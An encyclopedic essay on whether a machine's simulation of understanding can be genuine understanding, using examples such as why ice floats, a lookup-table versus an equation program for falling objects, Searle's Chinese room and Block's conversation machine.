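# Whether a machine's simulation of understanding can be genuine understanding, and how far it depends on human minds

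## The question and the ways a machine may depend on human minds

Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence researchers debate whether a computer system can understand a subject or can only produce the same output as something that does. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) criticized the claim that programs understood a short story about a restaurant if they could answer whether the customer had eaten the hamburger. Today the debate is mostly about language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT.

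Suppose someone asks a language model why ice floats. The model answers that water expands as it freezes, because its molecules settle into an open lattice that holds them further apart than in the liquid, so ice is less dense than liquid water. The person then asks whether an ice cube would float in pure alcohol, and the model answers that it would sink, because alcohol is less dense than ice. Finally, the person asks what would happen to a lake in winter if ice were denser than water. The model answers that new ice would sink, and the lake would tend to fill with ice from the bottom up. All of these answers are correct. A pupil who gave them in an oral exam would pass, and the examiner would say that the pupil understood why ice floats.

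The model may need nothing more to understand why ice floats. Or it may need an internal procedure that works with densities, not just a stock of sentences about ice. Other people would require some contact with ice, the experience of cold, or an intention to tell the questioner something. Most people who hold these views could agree that understanding is a grasp of how the parts of something are connected (here the lattice, the density and the floating) and still disagree about what that grasp consists in.

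### How a language model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune until the function predicts text well. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how it makes a prediction in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings. Each layer then adjusts the vectors based on the tokens that came before. The vector for "bat" may start with features related to both animals and sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network gives a probability for every token that might come next.

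OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve as training makes small changes to its weights over a huge quantity of text. Since "right", "around" and "back" are all reasonable here, the model learns to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a separate rule picks one. To write a paragraph about ice, the model repeats this process for each token, with the words it has already produced as part of the input.

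Most of the training text comes from people, though OpenAI reports growing use of synthetic data, which models generate. People also contribute to the next stage of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train some models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and many current models process images and sound as well as text. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so they are not a detachable filter over a neutral core. Finally, a company builds a product around the model. The product can run some outputs as commands, such as a web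 search or a calculation, and add the results to the model's next input.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective can produce complicated means of meeting it. Evolution, for example, selects for survival and reproduction, and it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This rebuts some critics' argument that a machine built to predict the next word can't do anything more, but it doesn't show that the machine understands.

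Memorisation is a more serious worry. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training text, but Lin notes that language models can reproduce snippets of it, especially boilerplate and famous passages. Many textbooks explain why ice floats, so the model's first answer is weak evidence of understanding on its own. The answer about alcohol is somewhat stronger evidence, and a correct answer to a question nobody had ever written down would be stronger still.

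### Intentionality

Much of the dispute concerns intentionality, the technical term for the property of being about something. Searle defines it as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. A belief that it is raining has intentionality, but a vague anxiety with no object does not. The term does not mean "intention" in the everyday sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, intending to do something is only one of many states that are about things, alongside beliefs, hopes and loves. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, was struck by how odd a relation aboutness is. Unlike a physical relation such as kicking, it can hold between a person and something that does not exist, as when someone admires Sherlock Holmes.

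Words, pictures and instruments are about things too, but their intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on people interpreting them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because designers and users interpret it that way. A state has original intentionality, often called "intrinsic", if it is about something whether or not anyone interprets it. This definition does not rule out machines, since original intentionality might still be a physical property. In the ice example, the sentences on the screen have at least derived intentionality, because English speakers read them as sentences about ice. It remains open whether any state of the model is about ice independently of such interpretation.

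### Two questions, and four kinds of dependence

This debate mixes two questions. The first is whether a simulation of understanding can be genuine understanding, and the second is whether a machine's dependence on human minds would disqualify it from understanding. A simulation reproduces the behaviour or formal structure of another process, while a duplicate is a second real instance of the thing, as a synthetic diamond is a real diamond.

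Whether a machine genuinely understands and how far it depends on human minds are separate questions, and answering one leaves the other open. A pupil in an oral exam has learned the explanation from a teacher and the language from other speakers, but examiners don't deduct marks for that. Lin notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned without any human game data. Its independence from human players doesn't show whether it understands Go or merely plays it superbly.

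"Dependence on human minds" is itself a phrase with several meanings, and four of them matter here.

The words on the screen may mean something only because a person reads them. Searle held that any intentionality, or aboutness, a computer seems to have is really in the minds of its programmers and users, who supply the input and interpret the output. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. An Egyptologist may find a message in the copy, even though the copyist meant nothing by it. If the model is like the copyist, any understanding of ice in the exchange belongs to the questioner.

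A machine depends in a different way on the people who wrote its training text, and this dependence can count in its favour. Some of those people had first-hand experience of ice, from skating on ponds or chipping it off windscreens. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes how humans can act as a bridge between a machine and the world through their labels, captions and feedback, which form a causal path from things to the model's outputs. People alive today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him, and some philosophers think a language model trained on those speakers' words joins the chain.

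Understanding may also require the machine itself to have capacities that people have and it may lack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models lack a certain kind of intention. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. A language model has no such intention, according to the paper, so nothing determines what its sentence means, and strictly speaking the sentence means nothing.

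The last kind of dependence lies in the concept of understanding itself. People developed the word "understand" to describe one another, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that its use assumes that someone who can explain a thing can also predict it, diagnose its faults and say what would happen if it changed. This is usually true of humans. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and the model may have some of these abilities without the others. It might explain perfectly why ice floats and then fail an easy puzzle about a loaded barge. That combination would be strange in a person, and the ordinary concept gives little guidance about what to call it.

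Most writers accept some of these dependences and deny others. Krzanowski attributes the apparent meaning of a model's output to its readers, but denies that the model inherits meaning from the people who wrote its training text, arguing that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. He also denies that consciousness would be enough to supply the missing meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the outputs are meaningless because there are no intentions behind them, but that readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. On their view, a person could learn why ice floats from a text that has no literal meaning. Queloz and Beckmann grant that the concept of understanding is shaped to fit humans, and take this as a reason to rebuild it for machines.

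Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes several views of how a language model's words could refer to things. Some authors hold that the words refer because the model's internal structure matches the structure of what they describe. Others attribute reference to the chain of human communication behind the text and give internal structure no role. A third group holds that only chatbots' words refer, because people gave those systems feedback during training. Søgaard counts sixteen possible positions, finds defenders for only five, and argues for a sixth, in which internal structure and chains of human communication both contribute to reference.

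### Which system, and which subject

Chen and colleagues recommend putting every claim in this area into the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand. The question "Does AI understand ice?" can't be answered because both S and T are too vague. They distinguish four levels for specifying the system.

| Level | What S is | The question about ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
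| Base system | A type of architecture or learning method, with no particular model yet trained | Can networks of this type understand why ice floats? |
| Trained system | One model with its weights fixed | Does this model understand it? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with resources it draws on as it runs, such as a search engine or a person's guidance | Does the model understand it when it can look up densities? |
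| Distributed system | The model and its resources, or several models, taken as one unit | Do the model and its questioner understand it together? |

The embedded and distributed levels can involve exactly the same equipment but differ in what is credited with understanding. Chen and colleagues draw a parallel with asking whether a school's graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands consciousness even if no single scientist does.

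Results at one level can be a poor guide to results at another. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also cites a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above a control group with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the control group. In a follow-up trial, the clinicians and the AI first made separate assessments, which the AI then combined. The clinicians' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Whether such scores amount to understanding is a separate question, but anyone who credited "the AI" with understanding medicine on this evidence would have to say which arrangement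 they meant. That can be hard with commercial products, because what looks like one model may pass each query to one of several.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes understanding in a language model from the understanding that people gain by using one. It adds that how much people can understand with a model depends on how much understanding there is in it.

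We must specify the subject, T, just as carefully. T might be the use of the word "ice", the relation between density and floating, the chemistry of the lattice, or what it is like to step onto a frozen pond. A model could do very well on density and floating but fail completely on what it is like to step onto the pond.

Searle dismissed refinements of this sort. When critics told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, he agreed but said that it made no difference. He understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he held that a computer's understanding of anything was zero, like his understanding of Chinese. He is right that a scale of degrees can include zero, but whether a machine's understanding is zero may still depend on the choice of S. In his Chinese room argument, a man answers Chinese questions by following rules for symbols he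 cannot read. Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese, not the man.

### Who says yes, who says no, and who thinks the question idle

Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers", such as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, freely apply words like "understanding" to language models. "Deflationists", such as the linguists Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender, prefer to speak of statistics and pattern-matching. "Indifferentists" care only whether the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann think people take this last position in practice more often than they defend it in print.

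The labels are rough. Queloz and Beckmann count Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill as anthropomorphisers, while Søgaard places both among those who accept that models capture relations between words but deny that the words refer to anything. Lin credits current models with "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with the embodied, experiential kind that humans have. The AI researcher Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that there is "definitely no consensus" even on what it would mean for something to understand.

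Queloz and Beckmann argue against the indifferentists with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and gets a surprising diagnosis. She cannot tell from the model's 95% score on a medical benchmark whether to trust this answer. She might be able to tell from its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to ask what in the model produced the diagnosis, and whether it tracks the causes of the disease or only the way people write about such cases. This seems a good reason not to call the question idle. It is a weaker argument against someone like Searle, who could accept that the model's procedure tracks the disease closely enough to deserve the doctor's trust and still deny that anything in the model is about the disease.

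## What understanding is

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding something consists in tracking its causes. If it doesn't, evidence that a model tracks the causes of a disease would not show that the model understands the disease. Chen and colleagues compare the rival accounts using two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time.

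The first program, LOOK-UP, holds a finite table of measured falls. If a time is in the table, the program returns the distance listed beside it. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance with the formula d = ½gt² instead of storing measurements. Here t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP on times in the table. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

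Suppose LOOK-UP's table covers only whole seconds, and someone asks how far a stone falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has nothing to return. EQUATION squares 2.5 to get 6.25, multiplies by 9.8 and halves the result, which gives about 30.6 metres. A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to return the midpoint of the two nearest entries. If those entries matched the formula, at 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, the patched program would return about 31.9 metres. That is more than a metre too far, because distance grows with the square of the time, and the midpoint would be right only if the stone fell at a constant speed between the two entries.

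Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree about what both programs do but disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. "Dr Benchmark" chooses LOOK-UP for its higher score. "Dr Decode" chooses EQUATION because its formula captures something about how objects fall that the table leaves implicit at best. Dr Benchmark thinks good performance is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode considers the score only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Running the same test again would not settle the disagreement, since they already agree on the scores.

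### Having the right model inside

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. ("Model" here means a representation of the subject, not a language model.) Many philosophers identify understanding with knowledge of dependence relations, or how one thing varies with another. EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on this view because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP only pairs particular times with particular distances. Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and they disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the account could apply to machines if it required representations with the same causal or explanatory content, whether or not they are beliefs.

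It is less clear how much of a dependence relation someone has to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a dispute about a strip of litmus paper that turned red because someone dipped it in acid. Bradford Skow argues that a person could know this and still not understand why the paper turned red, because they have no idea how acid turns it red. Stephen Grimm objects that such a strict standard would abolish most everyday understanding. People who are chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, and few of them know the chemistry. The philosopher Insa Lawler draws the line between knowing why and understanding why. To know why something happened, a person needs only the information that a relevant dependence holds, but to understand why, they also need facts or principles that establish the connection. EQUATION may fail Lawler's test. The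 formula gives the distance for any time, but nothing in it explains why distance should grow with the square of the time. (Gravity adds the same amount of speed every second, so the object covers more ground in each second than in the one before.)

Psychologists have a related idea, the mental model. One version is a causal map, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Grimm calls such maps "mobile", because their variables can take different values, and anyone who grasps a map can anticipate what else would change. A pupil's map of floating would have one variable for the density of the solid and another for the density of the liquid. Asked about ice in alcohol, the pupil would change the liquid's density and see that the ice sinks.

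Other authors describe understanding as a kind of compression. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, contrasts storing a long list of disconnected facts with having a compact representation from which one can recover them. LOOK-UP needs another line for every new time, while EQUATION covers all times in one line. Wei adds that a useful compression must keep enough information to support an explanation. "Things fall faster and faster" would be shorter than the formula but much less useful.

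*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers an account designed for neural networks, in which a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current networks often meet these conditions but generally fall short of the scientific ideal, because their internal symbols do not correspond to the parts of the target, they do not explicitly reduce it to simpler parts, and they unify different phenomena only weakly.

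A familiar objection to model-based accounts is that a system could have the right representation and never use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though a study of their brain finds information corresponding to the law. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Likewise, a programmer could paste the formula into LOOK-UP's memory where no instruction reads it. The program would then contain the right representation but still have no answer for an input of 2.5 seconds.

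Defenders can reply that a representation counts only if it helps to produce the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ask whether this reintroduces the ability-based account. It need not, because the added condition concerns how the system produces its answers, not how good they must be. But finding a formula inside a system is then no longer enough, because researchers also have to show that the system uses it.

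### Being able to go on

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a similar problem in sections 143 to 155 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out a series of numbers. The pupil makes mistakes at first and then continues correctly. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must get before we can say that he has understood, and answers that no limit can be stated. A natural alternative is to say that understanding is a state inside the pupil that produces all the correct steps.

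Wittgenstein tests this idea on a second example. One man writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another man watching him suddenly says he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have simply recognised the series, or felt only a sort of ease and carried on with 41. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding. The formula, for example, could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. He compares the word "understand" with "can" and with the mastery of a technique, and advises us not to think of understanding as a mental process at all.

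In sections 179 to 184, Wittgenstein returns to the man who thought of the formula. The man may be right to say that he can go on, but only in suitable circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used formulas before. His words describe neither those circumstances nor an inner event. We judge whether he was right by what he does next. If he gets stuck, we may say that he was mistaken, or that he could have gone on when he spoke but has since lost track, depending on the case.

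Chen and colleagues list Wittgenstein among the forerunners of the ability-based account of understanding, on which to understand is to be able to do certain things. Later writers turned his idea that meaning is use into the claim that understanding is use, so a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. Dr Benchmark also holds an ability-based account, but gets little support from Wittgenstein, who thought that no fixed number of correct steps was enough for understanding.

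Which program does better on this account depends on which abilities the account requires. LOOK-UP does better if the required ability is scoring well on the original test, where it got 83% to EQUATION's 76%, but EQUATION does better if the required ability is answering for times outside the table.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding requires what she calls cognitive control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with her example of someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy. They may have only a dim sense of how that duty makes giving right. To understand why it is right, they must be able to use the connection, for example by drawing further inferences from it. By this standard, a pupil who has memorized why ice floats in water would also need to be able to use the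 explanation, for example to work out whether ice would float in alcohol.

Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why, but argues that these abilities don't set understanding apart, because ordinary knowledge requires the same kind of ability. For example, a person who knows that a traffic light is red must be able to tell when it is another colour. If Sullivan is right, we don't need to look for a special faculty of understanding in a machine beyond the abilities involved in knowing things.

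James Woodward proposes, more specifically, that "seeing" or "grasping" connections comes down to being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Both programs can give how much further a stone would have fallen in three seconds than in two, provided that both times are in LOOK-UP's table. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the formula gives a fall of about 5 metres in 2.5 seconds, but EQUATION can produce this answer only if its programmer has made g adjustable. Neither program can predict what would happen if the air were twice as thick. EQUATION therefore answers more of Woodward's questions than LOOK-UP does, and a physics student would answer far more than EQUATION.

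An ability-based account also needs a way to infer ability from observed performance. If EQUATION gives correct answers for falls in a vacuum, we could credit it with understanding falling objects, or only with understanding medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests would narrow this down, but any finite set of tests leaves some doubt. A researcher who holds an ability-based account may therefore still want to look inside the system to predict what it would do in untested cases.

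### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that the right abilities, however broad, are not enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. His argument applies equally well to understanding. He opposed the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He presented this view as an improved version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

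Block asks us to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour. There is a finite number of them, because there are only so many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time. A large team of programmers picks out those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and records them all. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types out its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, chooses one and types its fourth, and so on for the hour. The argument has four steps:

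1. If the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks is sufficient for intelligence, everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this view psychologism.

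The argument depends mostly on its third step. Block supports it by asking who thought of the machine's replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares this with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. He would also count Martians as intelligent if they conversed as well as humans but processed information quite differently. He denies only that looking up recorded replies is one of the methods that count.

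Many people reply that such a machine is impossible. In a rough calculation, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The number of possible conversations is then 10¹⁵ to the hundredth power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly implies that nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

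This answer works against Dr Benchmark's claim that performance constitutes understanding, but much less well against the view that performance is evidence of understanding. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a similar reply from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They argue that Alan Turing never tried to define thinking and claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, so a table that cannot actually exist is no threat to his claim. The table's impossibility even strengthens the evidence, because a real machine that keeps up an unrestricted conversation cannot be looking up whole conversations and must have some more compact method. That applies to language models too, although one of them could still answer a familiar question from something close to a stored reply.

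A table's size is much less of a problem when the subject is narrow. A table of every fall up to ten seconds, in steps of a thousandth of a second, needs only 10,000 entries. If EQUATION's inputs are rounded to the nearest thousandth, the table has an answer for each one. Anyone who defines understanding of falling objects as the ability to return the right distance for a given time would have to accept that this table understands them. The natural response is to require more abilities. Allowing for a thousand different strengths of gravity brings the table to 10 million entries, and a thousand densities of air brings it to 10 billion. Each new kind of question makes it less likely that correct answers come from a table, but never makes it logically impossible.

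McDermott himself rejects the third step. He thinks that people picture the simple program that searches the table and forget about the table itself. No human team would have to write the table. If we had a program that modelled a human mind and that we were willing to call intelligent, an automatic procedure could work out its response to every possible input in advance and store the results. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, and argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. Defenders of Block could answer that the thinking took place while the original program was filling the table, and that reading out the results later is no more thinking than playing a recording is singing. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour,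 not its inner processes. If he is right, an ability-based account could exclude the machine without reference to its inner processes.

Block has the stronger argument in this exchange. It is very hard to believe that the 10,000-entry table understands falling objects as well as a program that calculates the distances. But his argument rules out only one way of producing answers, which is looking them up. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, so we cannot tell from his argument whether a system that works differently has enough of it.

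### Two optional requirements

Chen and colleagues treat two further requirements as additions to either kind of account. The history requirement (which they call "etiology-based") is that a system's representations or abilities must have the right kind of causal history connecting them to their subject. The experience requirement ("phenomenology-based") is that understanding must involve or arise from conscious experience.

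The history requirement gives a less clear result for the two programs. If LOOK-UP's table was filled with real measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, including the effects of air on them. That might justify saying that it understands something, but hardly that it understands gravity. We don't know EQUATION's history, although its accuracy suggests that measurements shaped it at some point. People may disagree about the programs only because they assume different histories for them.

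Philosophers also disagree about how far human understanding depends on how a person acquired it. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader with dyslexia who opens a history book full of falsehoods about Comanche dominance of the Southern Plains. By sheer luck, the dyslexia turns every falsehood into a truth. Kvanvig holds that this reader can understand the subject, as long as the resulting picture is accurate and fits the evidence the reader has. Duncan Pritchard disagrees because he thinks the grasp has to come from a reliable source. But he does allow some luck. If a house burns down and only one of many available sources gives the true cause, a person who happens to consult that source can understand why it burned down. Pritchard thinks they still wouldn't know why, because they could easily have consulted one of the others.

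The experience requirement does little to distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither program feels anything. Chen and colleagues note that even someone sympathetic to the requirement might treat experience as a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. On that view, perhaps nobody can form an adequate model of love without having been in love, but the understanding is the model itself.

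### What a test score is evidence of

The choice between these accounts determines what a finding can show. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety represented inside the system, another points to its excellent benchmark scores, a third has studied its training and its interactions with the world, and the fourth asks whether it experiences anxiety. Unless they say which account of understanding they are using, they will talk past one another.

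On a model-based account, a benchmark score can only be indirect evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, the score could constitute understanding, but researchers seldom treat it that way. They usually report scores on a reasoning test as evidence of a broader ability to reason.

In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) compares two people who pass the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. They give the same answers, but only the first knows the law. Licensing bodies can accept the risk of memorisation because people who pass have usually learned a good deal of law. We cannot assume the same of a language model, which may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

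### Degrees of understanding, and truth

Understanding comes in degrees. Wei gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it going around. That counts as understanding why in a primary school but not in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar, and an undergraduate's explanation might fall short before a panel of experts. As the setting changes, each person's understanding stays the same but the standard rises, from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding towards an ideal that Wei defines as meeting every finite standard.

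According to Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding*, people who are sufficiently committed to a theory of some subject understand the subject better the more they can use the theory, the better the theory fits the facts, and the better justified their commitment is. Someone could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a student might apply a false theory with great skill.

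Chen and colleagues point out that "deeper" also means something different on each account:

| Account or requirement | What makes understanding deeper | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based account | More basic principles | Newton's laws of motion go deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them |
| Ability-based account | Better or broader performance | Reliable answers about unfamiliar or counterfactual cases |
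| History requirement | More numerous, direct or accurate links to the subject | Training on pictures of strawberries as well as descriptions |
| Experience requirement | Broader or more intense experience | Having tasted strawberries as well as read about them |

EQUATION is not very deep in the model-based sense, because it uses 9.8 without deriving it from anything more basic. A program that calculated g from the Earth's mass and radius would be deeper, because it would contain a more basic principle. That principle would also give it broader abilities, since it could deal with the Moon given the Moon's mass and radius.

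Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true to the facts. EQUATION's formula is not strictly true of anything that falls through air, yet physics teachers use it to help pupils understand falling objects. Such idealisations are common in science, and include frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding, unlike knowledge, does not always require truth. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which can show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like even if its shade is slightly off.

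Those who think that understanding must be true to the facts reply that the false parts of an idealisation don't themselves provide the understanding. Michael Strevens argues that idealisations show which factors make a difference. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero because they are too weak to affect the behaviour it explains. In the same way, a physicist can ignore the air when explaining how a stone falls from a table, but not how a feather does. It would therefore be too strict to deny that a machine understands something just because its internal model is partly false. It matters whether the factors the model omits make a difference to the case in hand. Accuracy isn't sufficient for understanding either, since every distance in LOOK-UP's table could be a perfect measurement and the program would still have no answer for 2.5 seconds.

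## When a simulation is the thing simulated

When EQUATION calculates that a stone falls 30.6 metres in 2.5 seconds, it only simulates the fall, but it really does the arithmetic. Whether a simulation of understanding could be genuine understanding depends partly on whether understanding is more like falling or arithmetic.

Searle saw no reason to think that a computer simulation of understanding understands anything, since nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench us or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. Nor does anyone expect simulated lactation to produce milk or simulated photosynthesis to produce sugar. In his view, whether a computer is simulating a thought or a storm, it has only input, output and a program that turns one into the other.

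Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane and simulated digestion is not digestion, but lists other simulations that are the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates adding 2 and 3 gets a result as good as if it had "actually" added them. A program that simulates parsing a sentence parses it, and a program that writes music in the style of Bach writes music, whether or not the music is good. A miniature copy of a model of the Statue of Liberty is also a model of the statue. The rainstorm example therefore shows that some simulations are not the thing simulated, but not that simulated understanding is one of them.

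### What separates the two groups

Rapaport answers that addition and parsing are informational processes, and a simulation of information is itself information. Searle had already objected that "information processing" is ambiguous. If it requires grasping what the information is about, he argued, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, thermostats and stomachs process information too, so processing information doesn't make computers especially similar to minds.

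Rapaport also points out that a simulated hurricane can make simulated people simulatedly wet. We stay dry because we are outside the simulation. Language is different because the words reach people outside the simulation. An explanation of why ice floats that appears on the questioner's screen is as much an explanation as one in a textbook. But a textbook understands nothing, so something can display a real explanation without understanding it.

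*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) gives a more exact account for games. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the jumped peg, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. All that matters is which holes contain pegs and which jumps are legal. The player could use marbles instead, or even helicopters on a big enough board. Haugeland also describes a game with 33 dominoes and two baskets that looks nothing like solitaire but is essentially the same game, because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. A computer version of solitaire is likewise an instance of the game.

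Haugeland later compared artificial intelligence to synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds, rather than to imitation ones, which only look real. So a thing can be artificial without being fake. But the right structure isn't always enough. A silicon crystal has the same atomic arrangement as a diamond but isn't one, because diamonds are made of carbon. Sometimes origin matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, while any vodka is real vodka, no matter who made it. To tell whether a simulated X is an X, we first need to know what being an X requires.

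### Chalmers's principle

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a general rule that a simulation of X can be an X when being an X depends only on the system's functional organisation. Nunes and Antunes (2024) cite this rule against Searle in *Machines of Meaning*. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers defines functional organisation as the abstract pattern of causal interaction between a system's components. A specification of it lists the components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs, but not what the components are made of.

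One way to apply the rule is to imagine replacing a system's parts with parts made of another material that affect one another in the same pattern. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) calls a property that survives every such replacement an organisational invariant.

A simulation of rain is clearly not rain, since rain requires water. Simulated digestion isn't digestion either. Chalmers says that if metal parts gradually replaced those of a digestive system, digestion would stop at some point even if the causal pattern stayed the same, because digestion depends on a particular chemistry.

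Nunes and Antunes ask whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a heart made from different materials, and whether people with artificial limbs walk or only simulate walking. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, distinguishes a synthetic heart, which really pumps blood, from a computational heart, which reproduces the organ's causal structure in symbols but cannot pump anything. Pumping therefore doesn't require muscle, but it does require moving a liquid, which no program can do without further equipment.

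Calculation is a much better candidate for something whose simulation is the real thing. An abacus, a schoolchild and a computer chip can all add 47 and 38, and what they are made of makes no difference. Searle would reply that his adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality. A computer that types "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" does not know that the symbol means 4, so only the user takes the result to be about numbers.

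Haugeland shows that users can't read the symbols however they like. He imagines a system that produces strings such as "7401×", which is gibberish at face value. But if 7 means nine, 4 means minus, 0 means six, 1 means equals and × means three, the string means 9 − 6 = 3, and the system's other strings are also true equations. Very few readings would do this, so finding one tells us something about the system. It seems fair to say that the system does arithmetic, as long as doing arithmetic doesn't require knowing that one is doing it.

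A program that simulates a grandmaster actually plays chess. It makes legal moves, and its checkmates are real. The program may not want to win, but playing chess doesn't require that desire.

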